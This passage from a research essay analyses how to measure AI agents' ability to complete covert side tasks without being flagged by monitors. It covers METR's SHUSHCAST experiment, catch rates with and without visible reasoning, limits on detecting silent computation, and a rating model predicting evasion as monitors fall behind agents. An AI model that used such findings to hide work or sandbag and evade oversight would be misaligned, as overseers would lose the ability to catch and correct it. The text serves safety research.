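Both axes also solve a problem with METR's curve, which has to start at 100 percent even when a monitor catches many of the shortest side tasks. A logistic curve in $\Delta$ or $\delta$ can start lower, but if it starts below one half, the pairing has no deception horizon.

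An appendix, which Peters later described as brainstorming notes, converts the ratio back into hours. It finds the log ratio $\delta_{50}$ at which the agent succeeds 50 percent of the time, multiplies each main task's human time by $e^{\delta_{50}}$, and takes the median over tasks. Since the multiplier is the same for every task, the horizon is proportional to the suite's median main-task time. With $\delta_{50} = 0.22$, a suite of mostly one-hour jobs gives a horizon of 75 minutes, and a suite of mostly eight-hour jobs gives ten hours. An agent with a $\delta_{50}$ of zero, which could hide no extra work at a 50 percent success rate, would still get a horizon as long as the median main task.

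### Why Peters scrapped it

The project failed when Peters implemented it on Control Arena, a collection of test settings that pair a legitimate task with a covert one. In October 2025 he wrote that the idea of a monitor-independent horizon had "collapsed under monitor/model dependence and task asymmetries". He didn't elaborate, but either problem would plausibly make this design unworkable.

A shared axis works only if tasks keep roughly the same order of difficulty whichever monitor and agent are used. Suppose two tasks have overheads of 10 and 40 minutes. Monitor A misses 70 percent of sabotage on the first and 30 percent on the second, and monitor B does the reverse. Success then falls with overhead against A, as expected, but rises against B. Because the fit can't produce a rising curve, it would return a flat line at 50 percent for B, with no single crossing point to read off. Peters's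 notes on adding new monitors include a check that the order of tasks doesn't change too much from one monitor to the next.

Even with a single monitor, two side tasks that each take a person 15 minutes may differ in how easily they are noticed. One may produce a change that any reader would question, while the other looks like routine work. Human time doesn't capture that difference, because nobody was watching the humans. It predicts agents' success on ordinary tasks because many of the obstacles that slow people down also defeat agents. But the risk of being noticed slows people down only if they know someone is watching and try to avoid detection.

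Timing people against a live monitor, and counting only the runs it doesn't flag, would make the human time depend on detectability again. Each monitor would then need its own human trials, and human time would no longer be a common axis across monitors. Peters's next project instead measured the capability of attackers and monitors separately, with an allowance for task bias.

### How far off a human time can be

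All four candidate times are also subject to large measurement error. In its March 2026 note, METR estimated this error from tasks that several baseliners had finished. About 80 percent of single baselines fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length. For researchers' estimates, METR compared guesses made in advance with times measured later on the same tasks, and 80 percent fell within a factor of 4. In natural logarithms, the standard deviations are 0.78 for one baseline and 1.05 for one estimate. When three successful baselines are averaged, 80 percent of the averages should fall within a factor of about 1.8.

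Human times have rarely been measured for the longest tasks. According to METR's January 2026 update, only five tasks lasting eight hours or more have measured times, one fewer than in the old suite. METR also revised the human times of 26 tasks in that update.

Random errors of this size can bias the measured horizons. The longest time estimates are long partly because someone overestimated the tasks, so METR expects most of its longest tasks to be shorter than labelled. That would make the best models' 50% horizons too long. The 80% horizons are likely to be too short, because a hard task labelled too short produces failures where the curve predicts near-certain success.

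METR tried two corrections. The simple one cut every task longer than eight hours down to eight, and it reduced recent models' 50% horizons by 10 to 15 percent. The other was SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Since nobody can remove the noise from the human times, METR added more. At each of several noise levels it created 200 altered copies of the data, refitted the curve, and recorded how the horizon changed. It then fitted

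$$\text{horizon}(\lambda) = \text{horizon}(0) \times e^{k\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the added noise variance as a multiple of what is already there, and read off the value at $\lambda = -1$, which stands for no noise at all.

This reduced Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes and raised its 80% horizon by 9 percent. Four different fitted curves gave corrected horizons between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes, a narrower range than before the correction. The agreement is encouraging, but all four depend on the same extrapolation into a range with no data. When METR added as much noise as the data already contained, Opus 4.6's horizon rose by between 0 and 150 percent. METR estimates that the correction reduces leading models' horizons by about 30 percent, but can't rule out any reduction from 0 to 60 percent. For models before Opus 4.5, the noise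 made little difference to the 50% horizon.

Errors in time estimates can also depend on task length. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug fixes from public software projects, uses annotators' time estimates, and Kwa and colleagues checked six of its tasks with contractors. Four tasks estimated at under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two estimated at one to four hours took two to three hours, within that range. Underestimating short tasks makes weaker models' horizons look too short, so progress looks faster than it is. This may partly explain why horizons doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days for models from 2024 on METR's own tasks.

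### Whose time, and which attempts count

A task takes much longer for someone who doesn't know the project well. On the issues from METR's repository, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. Agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than expected from the maintainers' times, so Kwa and colleagues concluded that a time horizon corresponds better to the work of someone new to the project than to that of a maintainer.

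Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, draws a harsher conclusion from the same numbers. He argues that the baselines are inflated, and that an engineer with the right expertise might finish a task listed at five hours in one hour. He also objects that METR recruited its 140 HCAST engineers mainly through its employees' professional networks, and that it ended up with roughly three successful baselines per task, some from the same people.

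Witkin also objects to how METR paid its baseliners. They earned $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, but only the fastest person on each task got the bonus for speed, so he thinks most people earned more by working slowly. Kwa and colleagues instead believe that, because bonuses depended on finishing, contractors had reason to guess quickly or to drop a hard task for one where they expected to earn more. Both could be true, if people padded their times on the tasks they finished and left no times for those they dropped. But working slowly earns more only if no other paid task is waiting, and METR's account suggests that others were.

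METR excludes the dropped attempts, so the listed time is too short if only the quick finishers are counted. Of 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench, 286 succeeded, and on the longest tasks the success rate was often below half. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives an example. With a cut-off at about eight hours, a task that takes people 1 to 10 hours and one that takes them 1 to 100 hours would get about the same baseline, because only runs under eight hours are counted.

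Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this bias and say it would make them underestimate models. They excluded failures because many seemed to have causes that don't apply to a model, such as boredom, interruption or a lack of expertise. The baseliners' own horizon, calculated in the same way as for models, was about 1.5 hours, although METR was paying for up to eight. Kwa and colleagues consider that figure artificially low for the same reasons.

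The method of averaging has a smaller effect. Baseline times have a long upper tail, and an ordinary mean would give times about 25 percent longer than the geometric mean, according to one of the paper's main authors, writing on METR's site about the limits of the method. With METR's noise figure, a log standard deviation of 0.78, and three or four runs per task, the gap should be similar, at 22 to 26 percent. The author adds that top engineers would be faster than the baseliners, and that treating a failed run as a minimum time would increase the measured task times.

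The sharpest complaint has been about researchers' estimates. No one successfully baselined the HCAST contributor's own task, so METR relied mainly on hours reported by a tester whom the contributor had hired, and both of them earned more if the hours were higher. METR's data list the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. Yet the trend hardly changed when the contributor refitted it without any estimated tasks, probably because agents failed nearly all of those tasks, so their exact length made little difference to the curve. The contributor warned that this might not hold for the next year's agents, and METR's finding that noise began to matter with Opus 4.5 suggests the warning was right. In the comments, one of the paper's authors wrote that METR had spent more than $150,000 on baselining and would probably move to another kind of safety argument before it had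 baselines for every task.

The main dispute is whether these errors affect the long-run trend. If every human time were too long by the same factor, the doubling time wouldn't change. Witkin replies that the errors are uneven, because specialists would probably reduce the times for long tasks by a larger factor than for short ones, and that true growth is therefore slower. METR's author answers that task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, so even an error that varies with length would change the doubling time little.

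Suppose, for illustration, that specialists would be twice as fast on the shortest tasks and ten times as fast on the longest. The ratio of the longest task to the shortest would shrink from 10,000 to 2,000, and the doubling time would grow by about a fifth, from 207 days to roughly 250, but growth would still be exponential. The same error matters more over a shorter period, and METR's author passes on a colleague's warning that without baselines for most long tasks, METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. Witkin goes further than this calculation supports when he says, in the discussion under his Transformer article, that people should learn nothing from the graph except that AI is getting better at software engineering.

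An overseer deciding whether to let an agent handle four-hour jobs needs an accurate time horizon more than an accurate trend, and the horizon can be off by a factor of 5 to 18 depending on whether contractors or maintainers are timed. The choice of person may matter even more for covert work, because a newcomer doesn't know what normal work looks like in a project. Secrecy might therefore take up a larger share of a contractor's time than of a maintainer's, and the log ratio would no longer cancel the difference.

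### How many people a covert overhead needs

Neither Peters nor METR published the calculation that follows, which puts METR's noise figure into Peters's design. Suppose different people work in the two conditions, with $n$ successful runs in each, and that single runs vary by 0.78 in log time. The standard error of a task's log ratio is then

$$\text{SE}(\delta) = 0.78\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

Setting this to 0.1 gives $n = 2 \times (0.78/0.1)^2$, or about 122 runs per condition for each task.

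The task that goes from 60 minutes to 75 would need 244 runs and about 275 hours of work. At Peters's rate of $100 an hour, this one task would cost $27,500, more than his whole first phase. The task that goes from 480 minutes to 495 would take nearly 2,000 hours, compared with 2,529 hours for the baselines of METR's entire original suite. If people fail half their attempts, as they did on METR's longer tasks, the number of attempts needed doubles.

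Even this gives an imprecise estimate. With a true log ratio of 0.22 and a standard error of 0.1, the 95 percent interval for the overhead on the one-hour task runs from about 2 to 31 minutes. On the eight-hour task, where the log ratio is 0.03, the interval includes zero. Measuring that ratio with the same relative precision as on the one-hour task would take about 6,400 runs per condition.

METR can live with errors of this size because its tasks are so far apart. Error along the horizontal axis flattens a fitted line by the factor

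$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}$$

where $s$ is the true spread of the tasks along the axis and $e$ is the standard error of each task's position. A logistic curve behaves in roughly the same way. For tasks spread evenly in log time over a factor of 10,000, $s$ is about 2.7, and a single baseline per task flattens the slope by only 8 percent. Log ratios have a much smaller spread. If $s$ is 0.2 and each condition has three runs, $e$ is 0.64 and the fitted slope is about 9 percent of the true one. A researcher would see almost no relationship between overhead and success, even if a strong one existed. With 122 runs per condition, the slope would be 80 percent of its true value.

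Having the same people work in both conditions would reduce the numbers, because a person's general speed affects both times and drops out of the ratio. If a share $\rho$ of the variance repeats when the same person does the task again, the requirement becomes

$$n = 2(1-\rho)\left(\frac{0.78}{0.1}\right)^2$$

The study needs 61 people per task if $\rho = 0.5$ and 25 if $\rho = 0.8$, with each person doing two runs. But a person who has already solved the main task will solve it faster the second time. Researchers could have half the people start with the covert version, which would cancel out the gain if it were the same in either order. It may not be, because people who start with the covert version have done both tasks before their second run and have learned more than those who have done only one. Giving each person two similar tasks instead of the same task twice avoids this learning,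 but the difference between the tasks adds noise.

Peters ruled out repeats and relied on a statistical model of each person's speed. In slightly simplified notation, the log time of person $i$ on task $j$ is

$$\log t_{ij} = \alpha + a_j + u_i + (c + d_j)\,x_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $\alpha$ is the overall average, $a_j$ is how much longer than average the task is, $u_i$ is how slow the person is, and $x_{ij}$ is 1 in the covert condition and 0 otherwise. The average log overhead is $c$, the task's departure from it is $d_j$, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is whatever remains. The model estimates $u_i$ from everything a person does, so each run can be adjusted for a fast or slow worker. If speed explains half the variance and the model estimates it perfectly, the requirement again falls to 61 runs per condition. In practice it would fall by less, because a few very short calibration tasks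 may say little about how someone copes with a four-hour one, and because part of the noise comes from whether a person happens to know the particular tool that a task requires.

The model estimates $c$ much more accurately, since every task contributes to it. A few hundred runs in total could be enough to estimate the average overhead of covert work, if overheads don't differ too much between tasks. But a deception horizon requires the separate values $d_j$, because a curve can't be fitted if every task is given the average value.

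A cheaper design would avoid the subtraction. Researchers could time the main task and the side task separately, with about three people each, and use both times to predict covert success. Each time would usually be within a factor of two of the true value, which is accurate enough if the tasks range from minutes to days. This design would not measure the extra time that secrecy takes, which was five minutes in the opening example, but given METR's noise figures, no affordable number of runs could have measured those five minutes.

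## METR's test of whether evasion depends on task length

Timing the main task and the side task separately is feasible, but the times are useful only if at least one of them predicts whether an agent gets caught. METR looked for such a relationship in its January 2026 side-task experiment, a prototype evaluation called SHUSHCAST, and found no convincing evidence of one. A task's length may have little to do with how easily an agent can hide something in it, or the experiment's 15 tasks, most of them short, may have been too few to show a relationship that exists.

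### The tasks

SHUSHCAST combines six main tasks with nine side tasks. The main tasks come from HCAST, which supplies most of the tasks for METR's ordinary time horizons. The shortest, looking up a vote count from an Austrian election, takes a person about two minutes. In another, the agent must identify a molecule from its formula and a description of its spectrum (16 minutes). Three are levels of the same puzzle, in which the agent must get a secret out of a small language model (30, 60 and 75 minutes). The longest is an exercise from a machine-learning bootcamp. METR's text gives four hours as the top of the range, but its table lists the exercise at 480 minutes, or eight hours.

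The side tasks are much shorter:

| Side task | Human time |
|---|---|
| Count the odd numbers in a list of seven | 9 seconds |
| Count the fruits in a list of 16 | 30 seconds |
| Copy a line of text into a file | 1 minute |
| Look up a politician's name and write it to a file | 65 seconds |
| Install a software package (one harmless task, one with a severe vulnerability) | 2 minutes each |
| Install and run a tool (one harmless task, one that searches for system weaknesses) | 3 minutes each |
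| Solve a puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street | 2 hours |

Only two of the 15 human times are measurements, both of Wikipedia lookups that took less than two minutes. A METR employee who knew the rest of the suite estimated the other 13. Halving the bootcamp exercise from eight hours to four would change its position by less than the typical error of such an estimate.

The monitor received the main task, the record of the run, and an instruction to look for work on anything other than the assigned task, but it did not see the side task's instructions. METR set the flagging threshold at a 5 percent false-positive rate. A run counted as caught only if the monitor noticed the unrelated work and found it suspicious. Because most of the side tasks are harmless, a monitor could notice the work, correctly judge it harmless, and still be scored as missing it.

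### Trends across models, not across tasks

Models with longer ordinary time horizons caught more side tasks as monitors and completed more side tasks without being flagged as agents. When monitors could not see the agents' reasoning, the horizon ratio (the agent's horizon divided by the monitor's) correlated with the percentage of side tasks that went uncaught. When monitors could see the reasoning, METR had less data and the pattern was less clear.

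A time horizon for evasion would require a trend across task lengths, whereas METR's monitoring graphs show a trend across models. The ordinary method calculates a model's horizon by comparing its success on short and long tasks. The monitoring graphs also have hours on the horizontal axis, but those hours are the models' ordinary horizons, and each point is a model or a pair of models. If a monitor with a 4-hour horizon catches more than one with a 1-hour horizon, that doesn't show that either catches more in short tasks than in long ones.

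To test that, METR plotted the percent uncaught against how long the main task takes a human and, separately, how long the side task does. It tentatively saw noisy trends in both plots but considered the data too sparse to rely on.

GPT-5, the strongest agent, failed side tasks in only 9 percent of its runs, so its results in these plots mostly show how often monitors missed the side task. The hardest side task was the two-hour Jane Street puzzle.

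### What the monitors gained from seeing the reasoning

METR also compared catch rates with and without access to the agent's reasoning. It has corrected these numbers twice, most recently on 23 July 2026:

| Agent and version of the result | Reasoning hidden | Reasoning visible | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, as first published | 39% | 92% | 53 points |
| GPT-5, after the January correction | 30% | 88% | 58 points |
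| GPT-5, after the July correction | 52% | 80% | 28 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, before the July correction | 80% | 85% | 5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, after the July correction | 72% | 78% | 6 points |

The summary at the top of METR's post still gives the GPT-5 effect as over 50 points, which could lead anyone planning oversight to overestimate how much visible reasoning helps. In the January figures, visible reasoning reduced the share of missed side tasks from 70 percent to 12, but the corrected reduction is from 48 percent to 20.

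These rates are averages, across all monitors including weak ones, of the share of completed side tasks each monitor flagged in the transcripts it could process. The two agents' rates are not directly comparable because they come from different mixes of runs. At OpenAI's request, METR also showed GPT-5's visible-reasoning transcripts only to OpenAI's own models.

METR suggests two explanations for why showing monitors the reasoning traces had only a small effect for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its traces were summaries, while GPT-5's were complete, and monitors already caught it often without them. The second explanation is probably not enough, because the miss rate also fell by a smaller proportion for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (from 28% to 22%) than for GPT-5 (from 48% to 20%), although the misses that remained could be harder to eliminate.

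The comparison provides little evidence about task length, because METR could run the agents with visible reasoning on only some of the main tasks. Its access to the reasoning conflicted with the data-retention rules for tasks it keeps private.

### How large a trend the test could detect

The threshold is one source of error. METR notes that even with 120 innocent runs for an agent and monitor, about six of them determine where the 5 percent mark falls. If the runs are independent, the threshold's true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 9 percent. The confidence intervals for the percent uncaught were at most about 10 points wide when METR held the threshold fixed and resampled the runs, but some were about 50 points wide when it recalculated the threshold for each resample, as it did for the published results.

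Using one threshold for all six main tasks could also create or hide a trend with length. Suppose the 120 innocent runs were split evenly, with 20 for each main task, and all six false alarms came from the longest task, the bootcamp exercise. The monitor would then flag 30 percent of innocent runs on that task and none on the others. Sabotage would seem easier to catch on longer tasks only because the monitor flagged more runs there, whether or not they contained sabotage. Separate thresholds would avoid this, but with 20 innocent runs per task, each threshold would depend on a single run.

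For a question about task length, the number of tasks matters more than the number of runs. METR's intervals don't directly account for the choice of side tasks, whereas the bootstrap for ordinary time horizons resamples whole task families. By a rough calculation that is not METR's, with nine tasks the correlation between log human time and evasion would have to exceed 0.67, in either direction, to be significant at the 5 percent level. With the six main tasks it would have to exceed 0.81, and three of those six belong to one family.

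On METR's ordinary tasks, log human time explains about 83 percent of the variation in average success, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.91. A suite with a narrower range of lengths would show a weaker correlation even if the underlying relationship were the same:

$$r' = \frac{rk}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2k^2}}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation in the wide suite, $r'$ is the expected correlation in the narrow one, and $k$ is the narrow suite's spread of log times divided by the wide suite's. If ordinary tasks are spread evenly over a factor of 10,000, $k$ is about 0.68 for the nine side tasks, and $r'$ is 0.83. A correlation that strong would probably have been noticeable.

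But this depends almost entirely on the Jane Street puzzle. Without it, the side tasks range only from 9 seconds to 3 minutes, $k$ falls to 0.38, and the expected correlation is 0.65. With eight tasks, the correlation would have to reach 0.71 to pass the test. These tasks' lengths also differ from one another by about as much as METR's estimates are typically off, although estimates for very short tasks may be more accurate. SHUSHCAST could therefore detect a very strong effect of side-task length if one puzzle was representative of long side tasks, but it had little chance of detecting a moderate effect.

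Weak elicitation also makes a null result more likely, because METR expects better-prompted agents to use more complex strategies, whose success would depend more on task length.

METR scored transcripts that were too long for a monitor to read as entirely innocent, and most of these came from agents with visible reasoning. When METR separately analyzed only the runs that every monitor could process, visible reasoning made agents easier for all monitors to catch. That filter can't correct the trend with length, because it removes the long runs, which METR suspects are harder to monitor. METR planned to split long transcripts into pieces instead.

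### Too small a test, or the wrong measure

METR attributes the missing trend mainly to its set-up, and hopes that more, and more varied, tasks and better elicitation would reveal one. The calculation above supports that explanation. But some of METR's other results suggest that the time a task takes humans might be a poor predictor of evasion even in a much larger test.

As a monitor, GPT-5 caught nearly every completed run of two side tasks, the Jane Street puzzle, which takes a human two hours, and the tool that searches for weaknesses, which takes three minutes. This 40-fold difference in human time had almost no effect on detection. Its misses tended to be on side tasks that an agent could do mostly in its reasoning, leaving only a short answer to write down. METR doubts that even a very capable monitor could reasonably be expected to notice such cases.

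Monitors also missed side tasks for two reasons. Sometimes they overlooked the activity, and except among the very strongest monitors, this happened more often on longer main tasks. Monitors also fairly often described the activity correctly but accepted it as part of the main task. Length could easily affect the first kind of miss, since there is more to read, but it has no obvious effect on the second, because an action can look like part of the job whether the job takes two minutes or eight hours.

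METR wants future evaluations to separate two abilities that SHUSHCAST mixed. The first is carrying out harmful actions in a computer system, such as gaining permissions the agent shouldn't have. These actions change something, so a perfect monitor could always tell whether the agent completed the side task. The second is silent computation, or reasoning that an observer can't see. For example, an agent that works out how to underperform on a test may leave no evidence in the record of what it did.

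A general limit on detection explains why this distinction matters for time horizons. Let $D$ be the total variation distance between the transcripts of innocent runs and those with a side task. It is 0 if the two groups are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. For any monitor,

$$\text{catch rate} \le \text{false-positive rate} + D$$

This follows from the definition of $D$, the largest difference in flagging rates that any rule for flagging transcripts could produce between the two groups. If silent computation leaves the transcripts unchanged, $D$ is zero, and a monitor with a 5 percent false-positive rate catches at most 5 percent of side tasks, whether the computation would take a person one minute or ten hours. Evasion would then have no 50% horizon.

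*The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested this limit with artificial agent transcripts that, at any length, contained no information about which group they belonged to. The monitors' accuracy stayed between 49.6 and 50.3 percent as the transcripts grew from 2 to 64 turns.

When the side task does leave evidence, the amount of visible work may predict detection better than human time. In a simpler experiment with pairs of questions, METR found in October 2025 that evasion fell as the side tasks needed more tokens to solve. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (Yong, Arnav and colleagues, 2026) reports that hidden work was easier to catch when it required more reasoning or longer runs, based on a SHUSHCAST collection of 44 side tasks and other tests. In both experiments the monitors read the agents' written reasoning, so the results may not apply to monitors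 that see only actions.

Tokens are also specific to a model, unlike human hours. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, a blog post covering 11 models from six families, argues that whether a task requires written reasoning depends on both the model and the task, and not on difficulty alone. The post adds that models often write out reasoning they don't need, and that further training could remove this habit. One agent might therefore have to write out its reasoning for a side task that another can do without writing any, so the order of tasks from easy to hard to hide would differ between agents. Peters ran into the same kind of problem when he tried to build one scale for every agent and monitor.

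### Longer runs and the monitor

Most of this evidence concerns how evasion varies with the length or difficulty of the side task. An overseer deciding how long a job to delegate needs to know how evasion varies with the length of the whole run, and the results on that conflict.

*StepShield* (2026), which tests how soon detectors respond to rogue agents, found that all four of its detectors scored lower on longer runs. The best, a language-model judge, scored 0.71 on runs of 3 to 8 steps, 0.59 on runs of 9 to 14, and 0.47 on runs of 15 to 20. A simpler detector fell from 0.34 to 0.18, a larger proportional drop. Showing the judge more of the run did not always help, as it scored 0.59 when it saw the five preceding steps and 0.55 when it saw all of them.

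Yong and colleagues found the opposite for long runs. The results may differ because the two tests measure different things. *StepShield* scores how promptly a detector reacts, and irrelevant early steps can interfere with detection. Yong and colleagues' monitors judged the reasoning from a whole run, and a longer run gives an agent more chances to mention what it is doing.

The effect of length may also differ between monitors. In a second condition of *The Oversight Gap*, monitors had the information they needed to detect the problem, and their average accuracy declined smoothly as transcripts got longer, but no individual monitor followed that average. Two of the seven were nearly perfect on short sessions and barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-session results predicted the decline. A logistic curve fitted to the pooled results would have looked reasonable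 but misdescribed every monitor. SHUSHCAST's catch rates for visible and hidden reasoning are also averages over monitors, so they could hide similar differences.

None of these experiments measures the whole run in human time. They count steps or turns, and an agent may take 20 steps on a job that takes a person ten minutes or ten hours. Human time is probably the wrong measure for side tasks an agent can do silently, and nobody seems to have tested it well for side tasks made up of visible actions. There is some evidence that certain monitors get worse when the main task runs long, but not enough to say at how many human hours that happens.

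### METR's later work on monitoring

Soon after SHUSHCAST, METR's monitoring researchers began studying whether AI systems can tamper with their evaluations, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). They explored how to measure models' ability to reason about such tampering, an ability close to the silent computation that SHUSHCAST had not isolated. They also improved the automated monitors METR uses to catch cheating and deliberate underperformance in its tests.

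The newest work focuses more on particular monitoring systems than on general trends. In September 2026, METR published in its *Notes* a basic monitor that can block an agent's individual actions, along with the claims that must hold for it to be effective. In October, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents. METR's *Updates* report that they found several new vulnerabilities. This kind of test can reveal failures that an average over short side tasks would miss, but it doesn't give a success rate at each task length.

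A better test of length could use the 44 side tasks from Yong and colleagues. With 44 tasks, a correlation of about 0.30 would be statistically significant, whereas nine tasks required 0.67. The extra tasks would help only if the time humans need for them varied widely, with several taking an hour or more, and if long and short side tasks appeared in both long and short main tasks. Otherwise one unusual puzzle could again determine the result.

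## Adding the monitor to the fitted curve

METR's curve predicts success from the agent's horizon $h$ and the task's human time $t$, but has no term for the monitor. Suppose an agent gets a side task past a weak monitor in 70 percent of runs and past a strong one in 30 percent. Since $h$ and $t$ are the same in both cases, the curve gives the same prediction for both monitors. Even the best compromise, 50 percent, is off by 20 percentage points for each.

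Researchers could fit a separate curve for every pairing, as Peters planned for the deception horizon in *Scrapped Proposal*. But ten agents and ten monitors would need 100 curves, and curves fitted to tested pairings would not predict the results of untested ones. If each agent and each monitor had one ability score, 20 scores would cover all 100 pairings, including untested ones.

### Ratings from exams and from chess

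In the common two-parameter form of item response theory, which METR's method adapts, the chance that person $i$ answers question $k$ correctly is

$$P = \sigma\big(s_k(\theta_i - d_k)\big)$$

where $\theta_i$ is the person's ability, $d_k$ is the question's difficulty, and $s_k$ is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong people from weak ones. With good estimates for the questions, a test can be very short. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), fitted such a model to 192 language models' answers to more than 5,000 safety questions, and found that 75 well-chosen questions gave nearly the same abilities as the full set.

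Kwa and colleagues took the difficulties $d_k$ from human times and gave each agent, rather than each question, its own slope, so they can calculate each agent's horizon separately. In ordinary item response theory, one agent's score can depend on the others, because everyone's answers help to set the difficulties. Scores in a contest between agents and monitors necessarily have this dependence, because we can measure a monitor's strength only from its results against agents.

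The Bradley–Terry model handles contests between two players. Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952, according to Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. Each player has a strength, and a player's chance of winning is that player's share of the combined strength. A player with strength 3 beats one with strength 1 in three games out of four. Using $u$ for the logarithm of strength,

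$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(u_i - u_j)$$

Elo chess ratings use the same formula on a different scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Analysts can add a term for playing conditions, such as home advantage in sport.

### Peters's rating model

In November 2025 Peters proposed treating each control test as a match between an agent and a monitor, with the task in the role of the home ground. In slightly changed notation,

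$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a_i - m_j + b_k$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the agent completes the side task and keeps its suspicion score below a threshold. The agent doesn't also have to finish the main task, as it does for the deception horizon. The agent's ability is $a_i$, the monitor's is $m_j$, and $b_k$ is the task bias, which is positive if the task favours the agent. An agent with ability 1 facing a monitor with ability 0.5 on a task with a bias of −0.5 has log-odds of zero, or a 50 percent chance of success. A monitor with ability 1.5 would reduce that chance to 27 percent.

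Task bias is the sum of an average for the test setting and a deviation for the individual task, so the estimate for a task with few runs also uses data from similar tasks. Peters estimated that testing every combination would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so he planned to start with enough overlapping matches to connect all the ratings, then spend the rest of the budget on the combinations with the least certain results.

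The model needs no human times, but like the deception horizon, it assumes that the same tasks are hard for all monitors, because $b_k$ is the same for every monitor. Fang and colleagues describe a similar limit for rock-paper-scissors, where no set of strengths can reproduce which move beats which.

All the results Peters published with the proposal came from simulated data. Such results can show that the software recovers the abilities put into the simulation, but they provide no evidence about real models. He had begun to run the method on real tests from Control Arena, but in a later comment on his funding proposal, *Evaluating model attack selection and offensive cyber horizons*, he wrote that the work on attack selection and monitors "did not eventuate into a finished product". The grant's published output was a study of time horizons for offensive cybersecurity. Other researchers have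 since fitted a similar model to real runs, and their results bear on whether agents or monitors are improving faster.

### From the horizon ratio to an evasion rate

Ratings can be connected to ordinary time horizons with one further assumption. Suppose that a model's ability in either role is $\beta$ times the logarithm of its ordinary horizon, with $h_A$ for the agent's horizon and $h_M$ for the monitor's:

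$$a = \beta \log h_A, \qquad m = \beta \log h_M$$

Substituting these into Peters's formula gives

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\log\frac{h_A}{h_M} + b \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \frac{p}{1-p} = e^{b}\left(\frac{h_A}{h_M}\right)^{\beta}$$

The odds of undetected success are the horizon ratio to the power $\beta$, times a task factor $e^b$. With a $\beta$ of 0.6, the predicted rates are:

| Horizon ratio | Task favours the monitor (factor 1/3) | Neutral task (factor 1) | Task favours the agent (factor 3) |
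|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 13% | 30% | 57% |
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 43% | 70% | 87% |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has fitted them to METR's monitoring data. The slope of 0.6 comes from curves for openly assigned work, and the slope for a contest between agent and monitor could be very different. The form of the equation is at least consistent with METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), which found that the ratio seemed to predict evasion when monitors could not see the agent's reasoning.

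A ratio is also less sensitive than either horizon to errors in human times. If every task were listed at twice its true length, both horizons would double and the ratio would stay the same.

If agents' and monitors' horizons double at the same pace, the ratio between them stays constant, and so does the predicted evasion rate. An agent with a 1-hour horizon facing a 1-hour monitor has the same predicted chance of evasion as a 100-hour agent facing a 100-hour monitor. Growth in the agent's horizon alone therefore does not show that oversight is getting weaker. The harm from each success could still grow, because a 100-hour agent can attempt far more damaging side tasks.

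Small differences in how fast agents' and monitors' horizons grow add up over time. If agents' horizons doubled every four months and monitors' every six, the ratio of agent horizon to monitor horizon would double every year. If the two horizons started equal, evasion on a neutral task would rise to 60 percent after one year and 70 percent after two.

### Monitors that fall behind

An overseer may keep an old monitor because it is cheap or because replacing it means recalibrating every threshold. If agents' time horizons double every four months while the monitor's stays fixed, the ratio of agent to monitor horizon grows eightfold in a year, and predicted evasion on a neutral task rises from 50 to 78 percent. After two years it reaches 92 percent.

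Replacing the monitor regularly doesn't remove the gap if the replacement is always older than the model it monitors. A 12-month lag gives a constant ratio only while the pace of progress is constant. With a doubling time of seven months, the lag gives a ratio of 3.3 and an evasion rate of 67 percent. With a doubling time of four months, it gives a ratio of 8 and an evasion rate of 78 percent.

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that a weak monitor performs better when it is given more computation to read a strong agent's work, so extra computation can partly make up for a weaker model. The ability $m_j$ therefore describes a monitor with a particular compute budget and false-positive rate, and the budget has to stay in proportion to the number of runs.

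Human reviewers resemble a fixed monitor, because their unaided ability doesn't double every few months. If the formula held for them, the evasion rate would approach 100 percent as agents improved. But reviewers' skill at finding faults may have little to do with the length of task they could complete, and reviewers who use AI tools would improve as the tools did.

### Task bias that changes with ability

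Evasion could also change while the ratio stays the same, because a task may favour different sides at different levels of ability. Peters compares this to a chess position, which may favour one side among beginners and the other among experts. A side task that weak agents can do only by writing out their reasoning may favour the monitor, but once agents can do it without writing out their reasoning, improving the monitor does not help. On a task that always leaves visible evidence, the advantage could move towards the monitor as both sides improve.

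An average could conceal both changes. Suppose half of the tasks move from an even chance to 90 percent evasion and the other half to 10 percent. The average stays at 50 percent, but an agent that can tell the two kinds apart would attempt sabotage only on the first. Peters wanted to measure that skill by showing a model pairs of tasks and asking which would be easier to attack covertly. He would then fit

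$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(s\,|\Delta b|)$$

where $\Delta b$ is the difference in fitted bias between the two tasks. A slope $s$ of zero means the model is guessing, and a high slope means it reliably picks the easier target when the difference is large.

Peters considered adding ability-dependent bias to the rating model, but he expected it to need more data than his first experiments would produce.

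### How fast each side gains

The flat prediction also requires that a doubling of the horizon is worth as much to a monitor as to an agent. If the slopes are $\beta_A$ and $\beta_M$, doubling both horizons changes the log-odds of evasion by

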